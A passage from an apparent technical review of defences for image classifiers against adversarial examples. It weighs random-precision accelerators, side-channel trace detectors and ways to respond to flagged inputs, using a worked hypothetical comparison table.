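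The paper's headline improvement of up to 24.48 percentage points is against the Bandits attack at a larger limit of 12/255. Bandits estimates gradients from the network's outputs, and random precision makes those outputs noisy. Against AutoAttack at the same limit, the improvement was 8.24 points.

Better training alone can achieve a similar gain. The ResNet-18 variant that scores 58.50% on RobustBench has the same basic design as this network and uses fixed precision, but it was trained on 100 million extra synthetic images. Random precision might improve that variant too, but the leaderboard can't show whether it would, because RobustBench is meant for defences without randomness.

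Random precision is also weak against repeated attempts. If an image fools the network at 5 of the 13 precisions, one submission succeeds 38% of the time, but at least one of three succeeds 77% of the time. Evaluators have also overrated other random defences. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) re-examined a defence that applies random changes to the input and was reported to have 24 times the robust accuracy of adversarial training. The original test approximated the gradients of those changes, and a stronger attack with exact gradients showed that the defence was less robust than reported. This is not direct evidence about random precision, but it is a reason to test it with better attacks.

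Random precision would also complicate hardware detection. 4-bit and 16-bit calculations draw different amounts of power and may take different times, so a trace detector would need the precision of each inference and a separate profile for each class at each precision. With ten classes and 13 precisions, that would be 130 profiles instead of ten. Approximate multipliers make the same errors every time they process the same numbers, so a single set of profiles would be enough, although the defender would have to record it on the approximate hardware.

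### What to do with a flagged input

The device can refuse a flagged input, run it through a second model or ask a person. The table compares these responses in a hypothetical test with 1,000 attacked images and 1,000 benign ones. The network misclassifies 300 of the attacked images, and the detector flags 270 of those 300. The detector also flags 26 benign images. Of the 270, the second model misclassifies 40% and gives the same wrong label as the first on 20%. The person misclassifies 10%.

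| Response to a flag | Attacked images with wrong answers | Benign images refused |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore it | 300 | 0 |
| Refuse | 30 | 26 |
| Use the second model's answer | 138 | 0 |
| Answer only if both models agree | 84 | only those where they disagree |
| Ask a person | 57 | 0, but 26 wait for an answer |

Ding and colleagues propose refusal, which gives the fewest wrong answers. This is reasonable for a medical scan that someone can repeat, but a car that refuses to classify a road sign still has to decide how to drive. Refusal also gives a new option to attackers who only want to stop a device from working. They can submit inputs that trigger the detector, and the joint success rate doesn't count these as successful attacks.

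When the detector flags an input, the system can keep running by passing that input to a second model. Running the second model only on flagged inputs limits the extra computation when attacks are rare. If it takes ten times as much computation as the first model and the detector flags 2.6% of inputs, it adds 26% to the average computation per input. The second model must make different mistakes from the first, because the same attack often fools similar networks. Accelerators with random precision could rerun the input at another precision instead of storing a second model, although Fu and colleagues did not test this use.

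RobustBench includes two systems that combine an accurate ordinary network with a robust one. MixedNUTS, the more robust of the two, correctly classifies 95.19% of CIFAR-10 images when they are clean and 69.71% under attack. The best single robust networks of the same size score about 93.3% and 71%. Combining networks can therefore recover accuracy on clean images with a small loss of robustness, but neither system uses a hardware detector to decide when the robust network is needed.

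Most adversarial changes don't alter what people see, so a person can give a good second opinion if inputs arrive slowly enough. At 30 images per second and a false-positive rate of 2.6%, a reviewer would get about 47 false alarms a minute. *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* includes a human evaluation and cites earlier work on adversarial examples that fool people who see them only briefly. A reviewer therefore needs enough time to look at each input, and medical training if the input is a CT scan.

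EMShepherd needs only the trace and the predicted label, but a second model or a person checking a flagged input must see the input itself. A hospital that uses EMShepherd so that an outside monitoring company doesn't see its scans would therefore have to handle flagged scans itself.
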